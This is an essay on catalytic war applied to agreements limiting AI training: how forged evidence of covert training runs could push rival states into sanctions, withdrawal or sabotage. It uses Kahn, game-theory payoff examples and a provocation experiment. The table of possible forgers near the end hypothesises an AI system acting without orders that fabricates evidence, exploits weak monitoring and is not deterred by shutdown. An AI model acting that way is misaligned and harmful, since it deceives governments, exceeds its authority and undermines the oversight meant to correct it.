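# Forged evidence of prohibited AI training: how a third party could set rival states against each other, and how to find the forger

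## Catalytic war and agreements limiting AI training

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party sets off for its own purposes. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear state might provoke the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. Agreements limiting AI training may create a similar risk, and the third party would not need a nuclear weapon. If rival states agree not to train certain AI models, an outsider could fabricate evidence that one of them is secretly training a forbidden model, in the hope that the other will impose sanctions, leave the agreement or attack.

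A forged accusation is evidence, fabricated by a third party, that a named state is breaking an agreement. The accused state is the one the evidence points to, and the accusing state is the one that receives it and must decide whether to act. The third party can be another state, a faction inside either of the two, a company, an armed or exile group, or an AI system acting without orders. Nobody has publicly documented a forged accusation about AI training, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no binding agreement on AI training for a state to break. Any assessment of the danger therefore has to draw on nuclear strategy, game theory, cyber operations and older arms-control disputes.

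### Kahn's anonymous missile

*Some Problems in the Near Future*, an extract from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's book *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962), lists ten troubles that would follow if nuclear weapons spread to many countries. The last is "Catalytic and Anonymous War". With enough nuclear states, some would be able to aggravate a crisis between two others or start a war between them. Kahn imagined a nation that loses two cities to missiles from submarines of the American Polaris type. Several countries might own such submarines, so the nation would presumably be unable to tell which country had fired. Kahn added that an obvious suspect makes the attack safer for the real culprit, because the victim will look no further. If engineers could build bombs that fit in a suitcase, private groups could do the same.

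The entry just before it in Kahn's list concerns agents provocateurs. A large power that wants to attack a small one usually needs an excuse, to avoid a reputation for aggression. While the small country is weak, a convincing excuse is hard to find. Once the small country has nuclear missiles, the large power can arrange or fake a launch by that country, then present an ultimatum, a reprisal or forcible disarmament as self-defence. Kahn expected many onlookers to applaud if the incident were staged well enough.

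A forged accusation about AI training combines the outsider in Kahn's submarine example, who fires real missiles, with the fake offence in his counterfeit launch example, where the faker is one of the two rivals.

*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), an eighteen-page article in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*, took up the subject the same year. But the danger seemed remote while few states had nuclear weapons, and Kahn himself had tied it to their spread. The victim of an attack would have had few suspects, and each of them would have risked its own destruction if the victim guessed right. Private groups seemed unlikely to get a bomb. Kahn thought the world might have thirty or forty years before the system reached its breaking point, but by around 2002 that time had passed without a catalytic nuclear war.

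It is debatable how reassuring that is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines the related question of why the proxy wars of the Cold War never grew into a war between the great powers. It attributes this to continuous and sometimes barely successful crisis management, rather than to low risk. That crisis management depended, among other things, on direct communication between the two sides and on having hours to decide. Both would also have hindered an outsider trying to provoke a war, but they work less well if leaders cannot trust the information in front of them.

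### False information in place of the missile

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy and new military technology, revised the theory along these lines in an article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, which he then summarised for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He still defines catalytic war as a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers that is provoked by a third party, state or non-state. But in his account the third party needs no access to nuclear weapons, because it can manipulate the information that the two powers use to judge each other.

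He opens with a real example from 2016, when a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was made up, and Israel's defence ministry denied it. The episode is good evidence that a crude fake can draw a public response from a minister, but much weaker evidence about whether one could start a war, since it ended with a denial.

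Johnson gives several reasons why better fakes might do more damage. People under pressure fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, and a flood of data makes it harder to trace any one item to its source. Leaders in a crisis tend to see what they expect to see. He also cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake depends more on their existing beliefs than on gullibility, so some may believe even an easily debunked image. Some nuclear forces also stand ready to launch on warning of an attack, which leaves very little time for checking.

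He then sets out three fictional scenarios. In one, a non-state group runs a false flag, an act staged so that others blame someone else. The group uses manipulated data and spoofed signals against two rival states at once, and each state believes the other is the attacker. One, convinced that a strike is coming, strikes first, and the other sees this as unprovoked aggression. Johnson calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack". It is worse than a single deception because each side's angry reaction confirms what the other already believes.

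In another scenario, a third party floods social media and open-source mapping platforms with false satellite images that appear to show one state moving its mobile missile launchers. The rival cannot verify the images in time, its commanders press for action, and it attacks. The last scenario is the closest to a forged accusation. A state hires hackers to produce a fake video in which a second state's generals plot a surprise attack on a third. The hackers leak the video into the third state's intelligence system, where software helps to sort incoming material, so that the third state seems to have discovered it itself.

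These scenarios are hypothetical, and each requires that the fake get through, that the victim fail to check it, and that the victim then use force instead of calling its rival. Johnson acknowledges that they could end differently, since automated detection might expose the source of the leak, or the accused state might reassure its rival through a back channel. The real incidents he mentions, such as a 2014 hoax about a chemical explosion in Louisiana and a 2017 video of an American bomber supposedly dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a Lithuanian building, did not lead any government to fight. He has shown that fabricated events circulate and that some officials believe them, but it is still a conjecture that they can start a war between nuclear powers.

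### What an AI training agreement would prohibit

Training is the stage at which developers build a model's abilities by running enormous quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In an AI training agreement, states agree to ban or cap the training of certain models. A covert training run is one that a state carries out secretly in breach of such an agreement.

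Such proposals usually target superintelligence, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition is clear enough as an idea but hard to apply as a legal test. The permanent ban on superintelligence proposed in the US by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has the same problem. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* points out, regulators would have to decide at what point improvement across a broad range of abilities becomes unacceptable. Negotiators could avoid this problem by capping the amount of computing that goes into a model.

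A forger has to fake different evidence depending on whether an agreement bans certain AI abilities or caps the computing used in training. To make a state appear to have broken a ban on abilities, a forger could fake test results, leaked memos or samples of a model's output, and honest experts may disagree about what any of these prove. Evidence of breaking a cap on computing would involve chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can check on site. But a state may own many chips for legal reasons, so finding them proves little until someone establishes what they were used for.

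Katzke and Futerman argue that even powerful states have reason to accept such a limit. Like those who want their country to race, they assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a state would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project could finish. The winner of the race might also lose control of its own system, or the people who control the system might no longer answer to the public. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

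They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma and contrast it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise of restraint is worth little. In a trust dilemma each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it expects the other to race. As an invented example, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. If the state believes with probability *p* that its rival is holding back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. A state that is 80 per cent sure of its rival therefore keeps the agreement. If a forged accusation lowers that to 50 per cent, the state abandons the agreement, although the rival's conduct has not changed.

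The remedy that Katzke and Futerman propose is verification, a set of mechanisms for checking that each side complies. They are optimistic about it, on the ground that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be woven into the economy. I̶t̶ 

is the most doubtful step in their argument. Developers train ordinary commercial models on the same kinds of chips, in the same kinds of buildings, and a state with something to hide would presumably try to make the forbidden run look like the permitted ones.

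Others reject the premise that everyone prefers restraint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. A government that agrees with him faces something closer to a prisoner's dilemma and may never sign an agreement to limit training.

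### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement that bans or caps the training of AI models appears to be in force as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

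After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced that the two would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise does not cover training, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it is not in any written statement from the talks. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

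Wider efforts are at an earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders have signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Britain wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none of them limits training.

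The nearest UN precedent is not encouraging. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and negotiators seeking a binding treaty on them recently suffered another setback. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses the setback with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

Even without an agreement, a fabricated report of a superintelligence project could provoke an attack, if Katzke and Futerman are right about how states would see a rival's project. An agreement gives the forger other responses to provoke, such as sanctions and formal withdrawal, but it may also give the two rivals a way to check the report.

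### The nuclear and AI cases compared

Kahn's third party needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it unseen. Many more actors could produce a believable forged file and get it to the accusing state, but this kind of deception still takes some capability. Johnson thinks a cyberattack on nuclear early-warning systems would be beyond less sophisticated groups for now, and a file about a secret data centre has to be consistent with whatever the accusing state's own spies and satellites have found.

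The victim also faces a different question. In Kahn's example, two cities have been destroyed and the only open question is who did it. A state that receives a forged accusation has suffered no damage and has to ask whether the prohibited training happened at all. The main reason to think the AI case is less dangerous is that there are no deaths to avenge, and the grievance disappears if the evidence is discredited.

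The accusing state also has more time, at least at first, than a government that launches on warning and has to decide before a missile lands. A submarine's missile can arrive within minutes, while a training run takes weeks or months. But Katzke and Futerman point out that an attack meant to stop superintelligence would have to come before the system is finished. The deadline therefore depends on how far along the alleged run is, which the forger also invents. If the forged evidence shows the run ending within days, the accusing state has no time for a slow inquiry.

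Innocence looks harder to prove in the AI case than in the nuclear one. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris that investigators can compare with what they know of each country's weapons material, and a navy can try to account for its submarines and missiles. A state accused of a covert training run has to prove that no such run is happening anywhere on its territory or on computers it rents abroad. To do that convincingly, it may have to open sites full of commercial and military secrets to its chief rival, and refusing makes it look guilty even when the motive is ordinary secrecy. The difficulty depends on whether such a run can be hidden, which is disputed. Katzke and Futerman think that the scale of a superintelligence project would make it almost impossible to hide, in which case a few visits to the largest sites might clear an innocent state. But if a state could spread the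 work over many ordinary data centres, visits could not fully clear it.

### Forgery, honest error and bad faith

A state can also make a false accusation by mistake, without any third party deceiving it. Its analysts may misread a sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use and report a covert training run. Kahn warned of the nuclear equivalent, inadvertent war, which he expected to become more likely as more organisations, with uneven training and discipline, handled the weapons. Johnson writes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, and he blames weak institutional checks for the mistake.

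The accusing state may also know that the charge is false and want a pretext for leaving the agreement or attacking, as Kahn's large power did when it faked a small country's missile launch. Sharing the evidence will not settle that dispute, because the accusing state does not want to resolve it. If an outsider has deceived the accusing state, both governments have an interest in comparing their evidence and finding the forger. After an honest error there is no forger, and searching for one could produce a second false accusation.

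The accused state cannot easily tell which of the three it faces, because in each case it sees a rival announce something untrue. The categories can also overlap. A faction within the accusing government may forge a document without the leaders' knowledge, which makes the faction a third party. Leaders may also suspect that a document is an outsider's forgery and use it anyway because it suits them.

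## When a false accusation can push two rivals into conflict

A forged accusation does harm only when a government acts on it. The accusing state might impose sanctions, abandon the agreement openly or in secret, or attack the data centres where it believes the training is happening. Any of these can escalate the conflict, because the accused state knows it has done nothing wrong and will look for another explanation of its rival's behaviour.

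### From a forged file to sanctions

A cautious government would probably try sanctions first, because it can lift them later. Suppose its intelligence service obtains a file that appears to describe a covert training run, and the file fits what the analysts already suspect. The government demands that the accused state stop the run. The accused state denies that the run exists, but the government thinks it is lying and restricts sales of advanced chips to it.

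A state that was cheating could meet the condition for lifting the sanctions by shutting the project down and letting inspectors see the idle machines. An innocent state has no project to shut down, so it cannot meet the condition. It may well decide that its rival invented the charge to cripple its AI industry, and respond with its own trade restrictions. To the accusing state, that retaliation looks like a sign of guilt.

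The accused state could offer to open its data centres, but it may have a reason to refuse besides ordinary secrecy. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a strong country deciding whether to attack a weaker one that may have dangerous weapons. A fearful strong country attacks when it thinks the weapons exist, while a greedy one attacks when it thinks they do not. A weaker country that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces may do best to conceal whether it has weapons, even when it has none. The paper's example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none in the late 1990s, and did not reveal the truth in either period.

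Similarly, a government that has fallen far behind in AI may refuse inspections to hide the size of the gap from its rival. The parallel is loose, since ordinary data centres do not deter an attack as weapons do, but a refusal to admit inspectors is still weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

### Withdrawal and matching violations

An accusing state that loses faith in the agreement can also leave it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an unverified treaty would fail even without a forger, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. A forged accusation makes that fear more specific by naming a place and date for the supposed secret work.

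If the accusing state withdraws openly, the accused state has little reason to remain bound alone, and both resume training. But after an open withdrawal, the accused state at least knows the charge, and other governments may ask to see the evidence. The forgery could then be exposed.

The damage from a false accusation is harder to undo if the accusing state stays in the agreement on paper but secretly starts its own training run as insurance. Its leaders may regard this as the moderate choice, since it avoids a public quarrel and they can cancel the run if the charge turns out to be false. But if the accused state's spies discover the run, the accused state has real evidence of cheating and a good reason to start a run of its own. Once it does, exposing the forgery no longer repairs the agreement, because both states are breaking it.

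A secret run takes time to prepare, so analysts may well expose the file as a forgery before the run begins. But a government that has already begun its own secret run has less reason to share the file, because an inquiry might also uncover its own violation.

### Sabotage and strikes on data centres

A forged accusation would lead to violence most quickly if a rival attacked to stop the supposed training run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten such attacks whether or not there is an agreement, and they propose turning the threats into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under their proposal, a state that makes an aggressive bid to be the sole owner of superintelligence should expect its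 rivals to disrupt the project, by means ranging from espionage through covert sabotage to strikes on data centres.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives a motive close to the one Katzke and Futerman describe: a state's superintelligence endangers its rivals whether the state keeps control of it or loses it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that rivals have the means to interfere. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

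The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas in this proposal the attack comes first and is meant to be preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They write that projects are disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", so a forger would need to change only that perception. In its simplest form the proposal requires no treaty, so there may be no inspector or council to examine the evidence before the sabotage begins.

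Several critics have raised this sort of worry, and their arguments are given here as Hendrycks and Khoja report them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states see little of each other's AI work, and that a sudden jump in ability could take them by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems make conflict more likely, but reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal.

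A government that feared a rival's AI project could already bomb it without any doctrine. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change until governments can easily justify such sabotage at home and abroad. If that happens, a government that receives forged evidence would face less resistance to acting on it than it does now, which would help the forger.

They also propose a ladder of escalation, in which a state begins with mild interference and increases it if the rival does not respond. This should help against forgery, because a mild first step leaves time to discover the mistake. However, the ladder works by giving the target a chance to stop, and an innocent state has no forbidden project to give up. If its data centres begin to fail for no clear reason, it will probably strengthen their defences. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardens its project, while also rejecting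 demands for transparency and negotiation, has given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The innocent state can avoid that inference only by letting its rival check, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want verification measures such as data centre inspections. Without those measures, the accusing state could escalate step by step towards a strike on a project that does not exist.

The critics also dispute how much time rivals would have. Hendrycks and Khoja think the clearest ground for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. David Abecassis argues that this could run its course in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a forger could rule out a slow inquiry just by describing a recursion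 already under way.

The proposal has a further weakness if the sabotage is anonymous. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence, and in work with Oscar Delaney he doubts that states could reliably identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, since the risk of sabotage deters a state even if it cannot identify the saboteur. That may be true of a state considering a forbidden project, but an innocent state that suffers anonymous sabotage learns only that someone is attacking it, and it may blame the wrong country.

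Two other proposals from RAND would reduce the pressure to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. A government that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to panic over forged evidence.

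### How the same scare can have opposite effects

A frightened government does not always attack, and its response depends on what it stands to lose. In the two invented cases below, each of two states either holds back or acts, by breaking the agreement or attacking its rival. The numbers are one state's payoffs.

| | Spiral case | Stand-off case |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| This state acts, the rival holds back | 2 | 6 |
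| This state holds back, the rival acts | −6 | 1 |
| Both act | −2 | −6 |
| Holding back pays if the rival's chance of holding back is | at least 2/3 | at most 7/9 |

Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to the rival holding back. In the spiral case, holding back is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, or 10*p* − 6. Acting is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds.

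In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a state that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back also holds back. If a forged accusation lowers its confidence to 50 per cent, it acts, because it now expects −1 from holding back and 0 from acting. The accused state can work this out too. Once it learns that its rival has received the accusation, it becomes less sure that the rival will hold back, and if its confidence falls below two thirds, it also acts. A single forgery can therefore lead both states to act, leaving each with −2 instead of 4.

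The stand-off case resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Giving way is unpleasant, but a collision is much worse. In the stand-off, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and acting is worth 6*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 6. Holding back is therefore at least as good as acting when *p* is at most seven ninths, about 78 per cent.

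The same scare now moves the state in the opposite direction. When it is 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, it expects 3.4 from holding back and 3.6 from acting, so it narrowly prefers to act. At 50 per cent it expects 2.5 from holding back and nothing from acting, so it holds back. The forgery has made it more careful, but the result can still be bad. If the accused state notices this caution, it becomes more confident that its rival will hold back, and above seven ninths it does better to act. One state then presses its advantage while the other gives way, and there is no war.

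### Provocation by a third party with known motives

In both examples the scare has already succeeded. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström ask whether a third party could cause a scare even if both states knew exactly what it wanted. In their model, governments sometimes cannot ignore even a known troublemaker.

Two leaders, A and B, simultaneously choose a hawkish or a dovish action. If both are dovish, each gets zero. A hawkish leader loses *c*, an amount only that leader knows, and gains *µ* if the other is dovish. A dovish leader loses *d* if the other is hawkish. Baliga and Sjöström describe *µ* as a measure of greed and *d* as a measure of fear. If *p* is again the chance that the other leader is dovish, the expected gain from being hawkish instead of dovish is *µ* − *c* + (*d* − *µ*)(1 − *p*).

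Whether *d* or *µ* is larger determines how a leader reacts to a scare. If *d* is larger, acting becomes more attractive as the other side looks more dangerous. Economists then call the two sides' actions strategic complements, and each side's fear can increase the other's. If *µ* is larger, acting becomes less attractive as the other side looks more dangerous, and the actions are strategic substitutes. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the table changes nobody's choice and puts both earlier cases in this form. The state in the spiral case then has *c* = 6, *µ* = 4 and *d* = 10, and the state in the stand-off case has *c* = 10, *µ* = 12 and *d* = 3.

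The third party sends a public message before the leaders choose. The message is free to send and contains no evidence. Everyone knows that the third party wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. It knows A's private cost but not B's. Baliga and Sjöström have in mind an insider such as a politician or an intelligence agency. Their examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada, and the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency.

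When each leader's fear of the other makes both more likely to act, a provocation can work as follows. Suppose *µ* is 4, *d* is 10, and each leader's cost of acting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 (an invented range). Without a third party, a leader acts if the cost is below about 5.7, so each has about a 29 per cent chance of acting. A leader with a cost of 6 therefore thinks there is about a 71 per cent chance that the other will hold back. This is above the two-thirds threshold, so the leader stays peaceful.

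Now the third party makes a provocative announcement about A's country. B knows that the third party does this only if it knows A is wavering, so B concludes that A is about to act. B then acts as well unless its cost is above 10, so there is only a 50 per cent chance that B holds back. A can follow the same reasoning, sees that B has become dangerous, and acts. Each side's expectation turns out to be correct, and nobody has believed anything false.

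The third party does not gain from provoking other kinds of leader. If A's cost is 3, A acts anyway, and the announcement only makes B more hostile, which the third party does not want. If A's cost is 9, A holds back even after a provocation, so B might attack a country that does not fight back. With these numbers, the third party gains from speaking only when A's cost is between about 5.75 and 7, which happens roughly 6 per cent of the time. It therefore has to know A very well to benefit.

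Baliga and Sjöström prove that the third party's presence leaves every type of A and B worse off, including the most aggressive. Even its silence does some harm, because B infers from it that A is not wavering and may be a committed hawk. This effect is tiny in the example.

The two leaders might agree to ignore the provocation, but a leader who was planning to attack would propose the same agreement, so the proposal is weak evidence of peaceful intent. Domestic politics can also leave no peaceful outcome that both sides would accept after a provocation, if a leader gains enough popularity from responding aggressively or loses enough by looking weak. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 American presidential election partly because he had failed to resolve the Iran hostage crisis. They showed in earlier work that leaders who talk to each other can sometimes stop a spiral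 of fear before it starts, but they say it is unknown whether such talks could defeat a provocateur.

Provocation fails when each side's hostility makes the other back down. Any message that made B more hawkish would then make A more dovish, and the third party dislikes both results. It would therefore always send the calmer message, however inclined A was to be hawkish, and the leaders would learn nothing from it. Only a pacifist can manipulate the leaders in this situation, by staging something like a peace rally that emboldens B and persuades A to give way.

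Unlike this third party, a forger hides its identity, works by deception, and may want both states to fight instead of favouring one. Baliga and Sjöström think provocateurs are more powerful when outsiders cannot tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. They cite American naval patrols that officials sent back to the Gulf of Tonkin in 1965 to provoke North Vietnam, which probably could not tell whether top American leaders had approved them.

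In practice, a forged accusation probably works in two stages. It first deceives one government in private, which the model does not cover. Then the accusation becomes known, and each government has to guess how the other will respond. The model is useful for this second stage because, in it, a conflict can continue even when neither government is deceived about the provocateur. Exposing the forger may therefore not end the conflict if each side still expects the other to attack.

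A forger is also unlikely to know a leader's private intentions as precisely as the third party in the model does. Baliga and Sjöström consider a provocateur without that knowledge and find that provocation is more likely to benefit them when tension is already high. When tension is low, it may backfire by turning B against A while A remains peaceful. Such a forger would therefore do better to wait for a crisis.

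### Which case fits a feared covert training run

If the accusing state is deciding whether to start its own training run, the spiral case fits best. Hendrycks and Khoja, like Katzke and Futerman, expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the others. A state that believes this will see a race as bad, but holding back while its rival trains as a disaster. The more it suspects its rival of training, the more it will want to race.

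That conclusion depends on the belief that second place is a disaster. Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead, and note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, holding back alone might be worth −1 in the spiral case instead of −6. Holding back would then be worth 5*p* − 1 and acting 4*p* − 2, so holding back would be better whatever the state believed about its rival, and a forged accusation would not change its decision.

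Covert sabotage probably also belongs with the spiral case. Sabotaging an innocent rival brings little benefit, while sabotaging a real superintelligence project might bring a great deal, so sabotage becomes more attractive as suspicion grows. Fear of losing control of AI strengthens the motive for sabotage in particular. If a government thinks a rival's system might escape human control and threaten everyone, it could remove the danger by destroying that system, whereas building its own would add to it.

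An open strike on another nuclear power's territory is harder to classify. Suspicion again increases the apparent benefit, but the strike may bring nuclear retaliation whether or not the training run exists. That risk is presumably enough to deter most governments. It would stop deterring them only if their leaders came to believe that a rival's superintelligence would be as bad for them as a nuclear war. Some may come to believe that, and forged evidence that the run was nearly complete would make this more likely.

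A forger needs both rivals to react with hostility, but they may have different payoffs. If the accusing state becomes more aggressive and the accused state would rather give way than fight, the accused state may open its data centres or suspend even its permitted training, which ends the crisis. In a version of Baliga and Sjöström's model where the provocateur is unsure how B will respond to hostility, provocation still works if B is unlikely to back down, and fails if B is very likely to. An accused state can usually offer inspections. If no inspection arrangement exists, or its leaders cannot risk looking weak, it has less room to back down and a spiral becomes more likely.

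The model is most useful for showing which circumstances would make a forged accusation dangerous, which governments could then try to avoid. It does not give the probability of a war. Its two leaders each choose once, at the same time, and know the size of every gain and loss except the other's private cost, whereas real governments can wait, ask questions and change their minds.

### A laboratory test of provocation

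Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested a version of the model with 200 paid participants at a university in Mexico City in 2015. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between a hawkish and a dovish action, which the experimenters called A and B to keep the wording neutral. A dovish player earned 95 points against another dove and 10 against a hawk. A hawkish player earned 95 points against another hawk and 105 against a dove, in both cases minus a private cost that the computer drew at random between 0 and 95. For about four players in five, this cost made it best to copy the other player's action, as in the spiral case.

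Some groups had a third participant, either a peacemaker or a provocateur. A peacemaker earned most when both players were dovish. A provocateur earned 150 points if Player 1 was hawkish and Player 2 dovish, 90 if both were hawkish, 10 if both were dovish and nothing if only Player 2 was hawkish. All three participants knew these rewards. The third participant saw Player 1's cost, then sent both players one public message recommending either the hawkish or the dovish action. Each session had two halves, each with a practice round and twelve paid rounds, and the computer assigned partners and roles at random in every round. Some sessions included the third participant only in the first half, and the others only in the second.

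In theory, provocateurs should have sent the hawkish message only when Player 1's cost was in the middle range, or in about 11 per cent of rounds. They sent it in about half the rounds, regardless of the cost. The messages therefore carried no information about Player 1, and players with perfect foresight would have ignored them. *Third-party manipulation of conflict* gives the following shares of hawkish choices in the first half of the experiment, adjusted for each player's cost.

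| Situation | Hawkish choices |
|---|---|
| No third participant | 35.9% |
| Provocateur sent the hawkish message | 46.1% |
| Provocateur sent the dovish message | 23.2% |
| Peacemaker sent the hawkish message | 57.3% |
| Peacemaker sent the dovish message | 15.0% |

A provocateur's hawkish message raised the share of hawkish choices by about ten percentage points, although the players knew that the sender would profit from conflict. Adding a provocateur made no significant difference overall, because provocateurs also sent dovish messages, which offset the effect of the hawkish ones. A real forger would send only alarming messages, so the ten-point increase is the more relevant figure. Still, more than half of the choices after a provocateur's hawkish message were dovish. The figure for peacemakers who sent the hawkish message deserves little weight, because it rests on only 15 of their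 168 messages.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain the result with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. When people want to match each other's behaviour but cannot communicate, anything that draws attention to one option can make them choose it. A player who sees a public message recommending the hawkish action may distrust the sender but still expect the other player to follow the recommendation. If this is right, a forger needs less inside knowledge than Baliga and Sjöström's third party, because an accusation might draw both governments towards confrontation just by being public.

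Experience weakened some of these effects. Participants who had first played without a third party later ignored peacemakers' messages almost completely. They still made hawkish choices 49 per cent of the time after a provocateur's hawkish message, compared with 37 per cent after a dovish one.

The experiment is weak evidence of how governments would behave. Participants earned about 14 dollars each and had nothing serious to lose. They decided alone, could not contact the other player, and met new partners in every round, so they had no relationship to protect. The payoffs always rewarded players for matching each other, so the experiment did not test Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that provocation fails when hostility makes the other side back down. The provocateur was also known to everyone and offered no evidence. A hidden forger with a convincing file might have more influence, but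 a government, unlike the participants, can ask its own intelligence service whether the file is genuine.

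## Who could gain from framing a state

Officials who receive evidence of a covert training run can ask who would gain from forging it before any technician examines the file. Asking early helps because a forger may plant clues that point to another country, as hackers have done to disguise their attacks. Investigators who begin with those clues may never consider other suspects, and Kahn's warning that an obvious suspect protects the real culprit applies to them too.

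The list should also include real cheating, bad faith and honest error, which involve no outside forger. *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concerns an honest error. Two of the institute's analysts made a claim about Sanjarian, an Iranian site with a past connection to nuclear weapons work, and Fox News reported it. The institute then admitted that it had not vetted the claim as well as it should have, but defended the analysts' motives.

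For each possible forger, officials need to know why it would want the accusation to succeed, what access it would need, what it would lose if exposed, and what would count against suspecting it. Officials can easily leave out the last question, which keeps every actor with a grudge on the list. The entries below are guesses for an AI training agreement, and officials would have to adjust them to the states involved.

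| Third party | Motive | Access it needs | Risk if exposed | What counts against suspecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state outside the agreement | To weaken both signatories | Knowledge of what each side's spies have seen, and a hidden route for the file | Retaliation by both signatories | It is catching up while they hold back |
| Ally afraid of abandonment | To stop its protector settling with the rival | A trusted intelligence channel | Loss of its protector | A conflict would reach its own territory |
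| Faction inside either state | To end an agreement it opposes | Official files, or colleagues who handle them | Prosecution and loss of office | It could soon end the agreement openly |
| Company | To regain business that the agreement forbids | Records of chips, sites or customers | Criminal charges, loss of licences | Sanctions would cost it more than the agreement does |
| Exile or armed group | To bring foreign pressure on a government it opposes | Informants in the accused state, or a foreign sponsor | Loss of credibility and of its host's protection | Independent checks support its claim |
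| AI system acting without orders | To complete some other task | Internet access, accounts and weak monitoring | Shutdown, which may not deter it | Its activity logs show that a person gave the order |

### States, factions and companies

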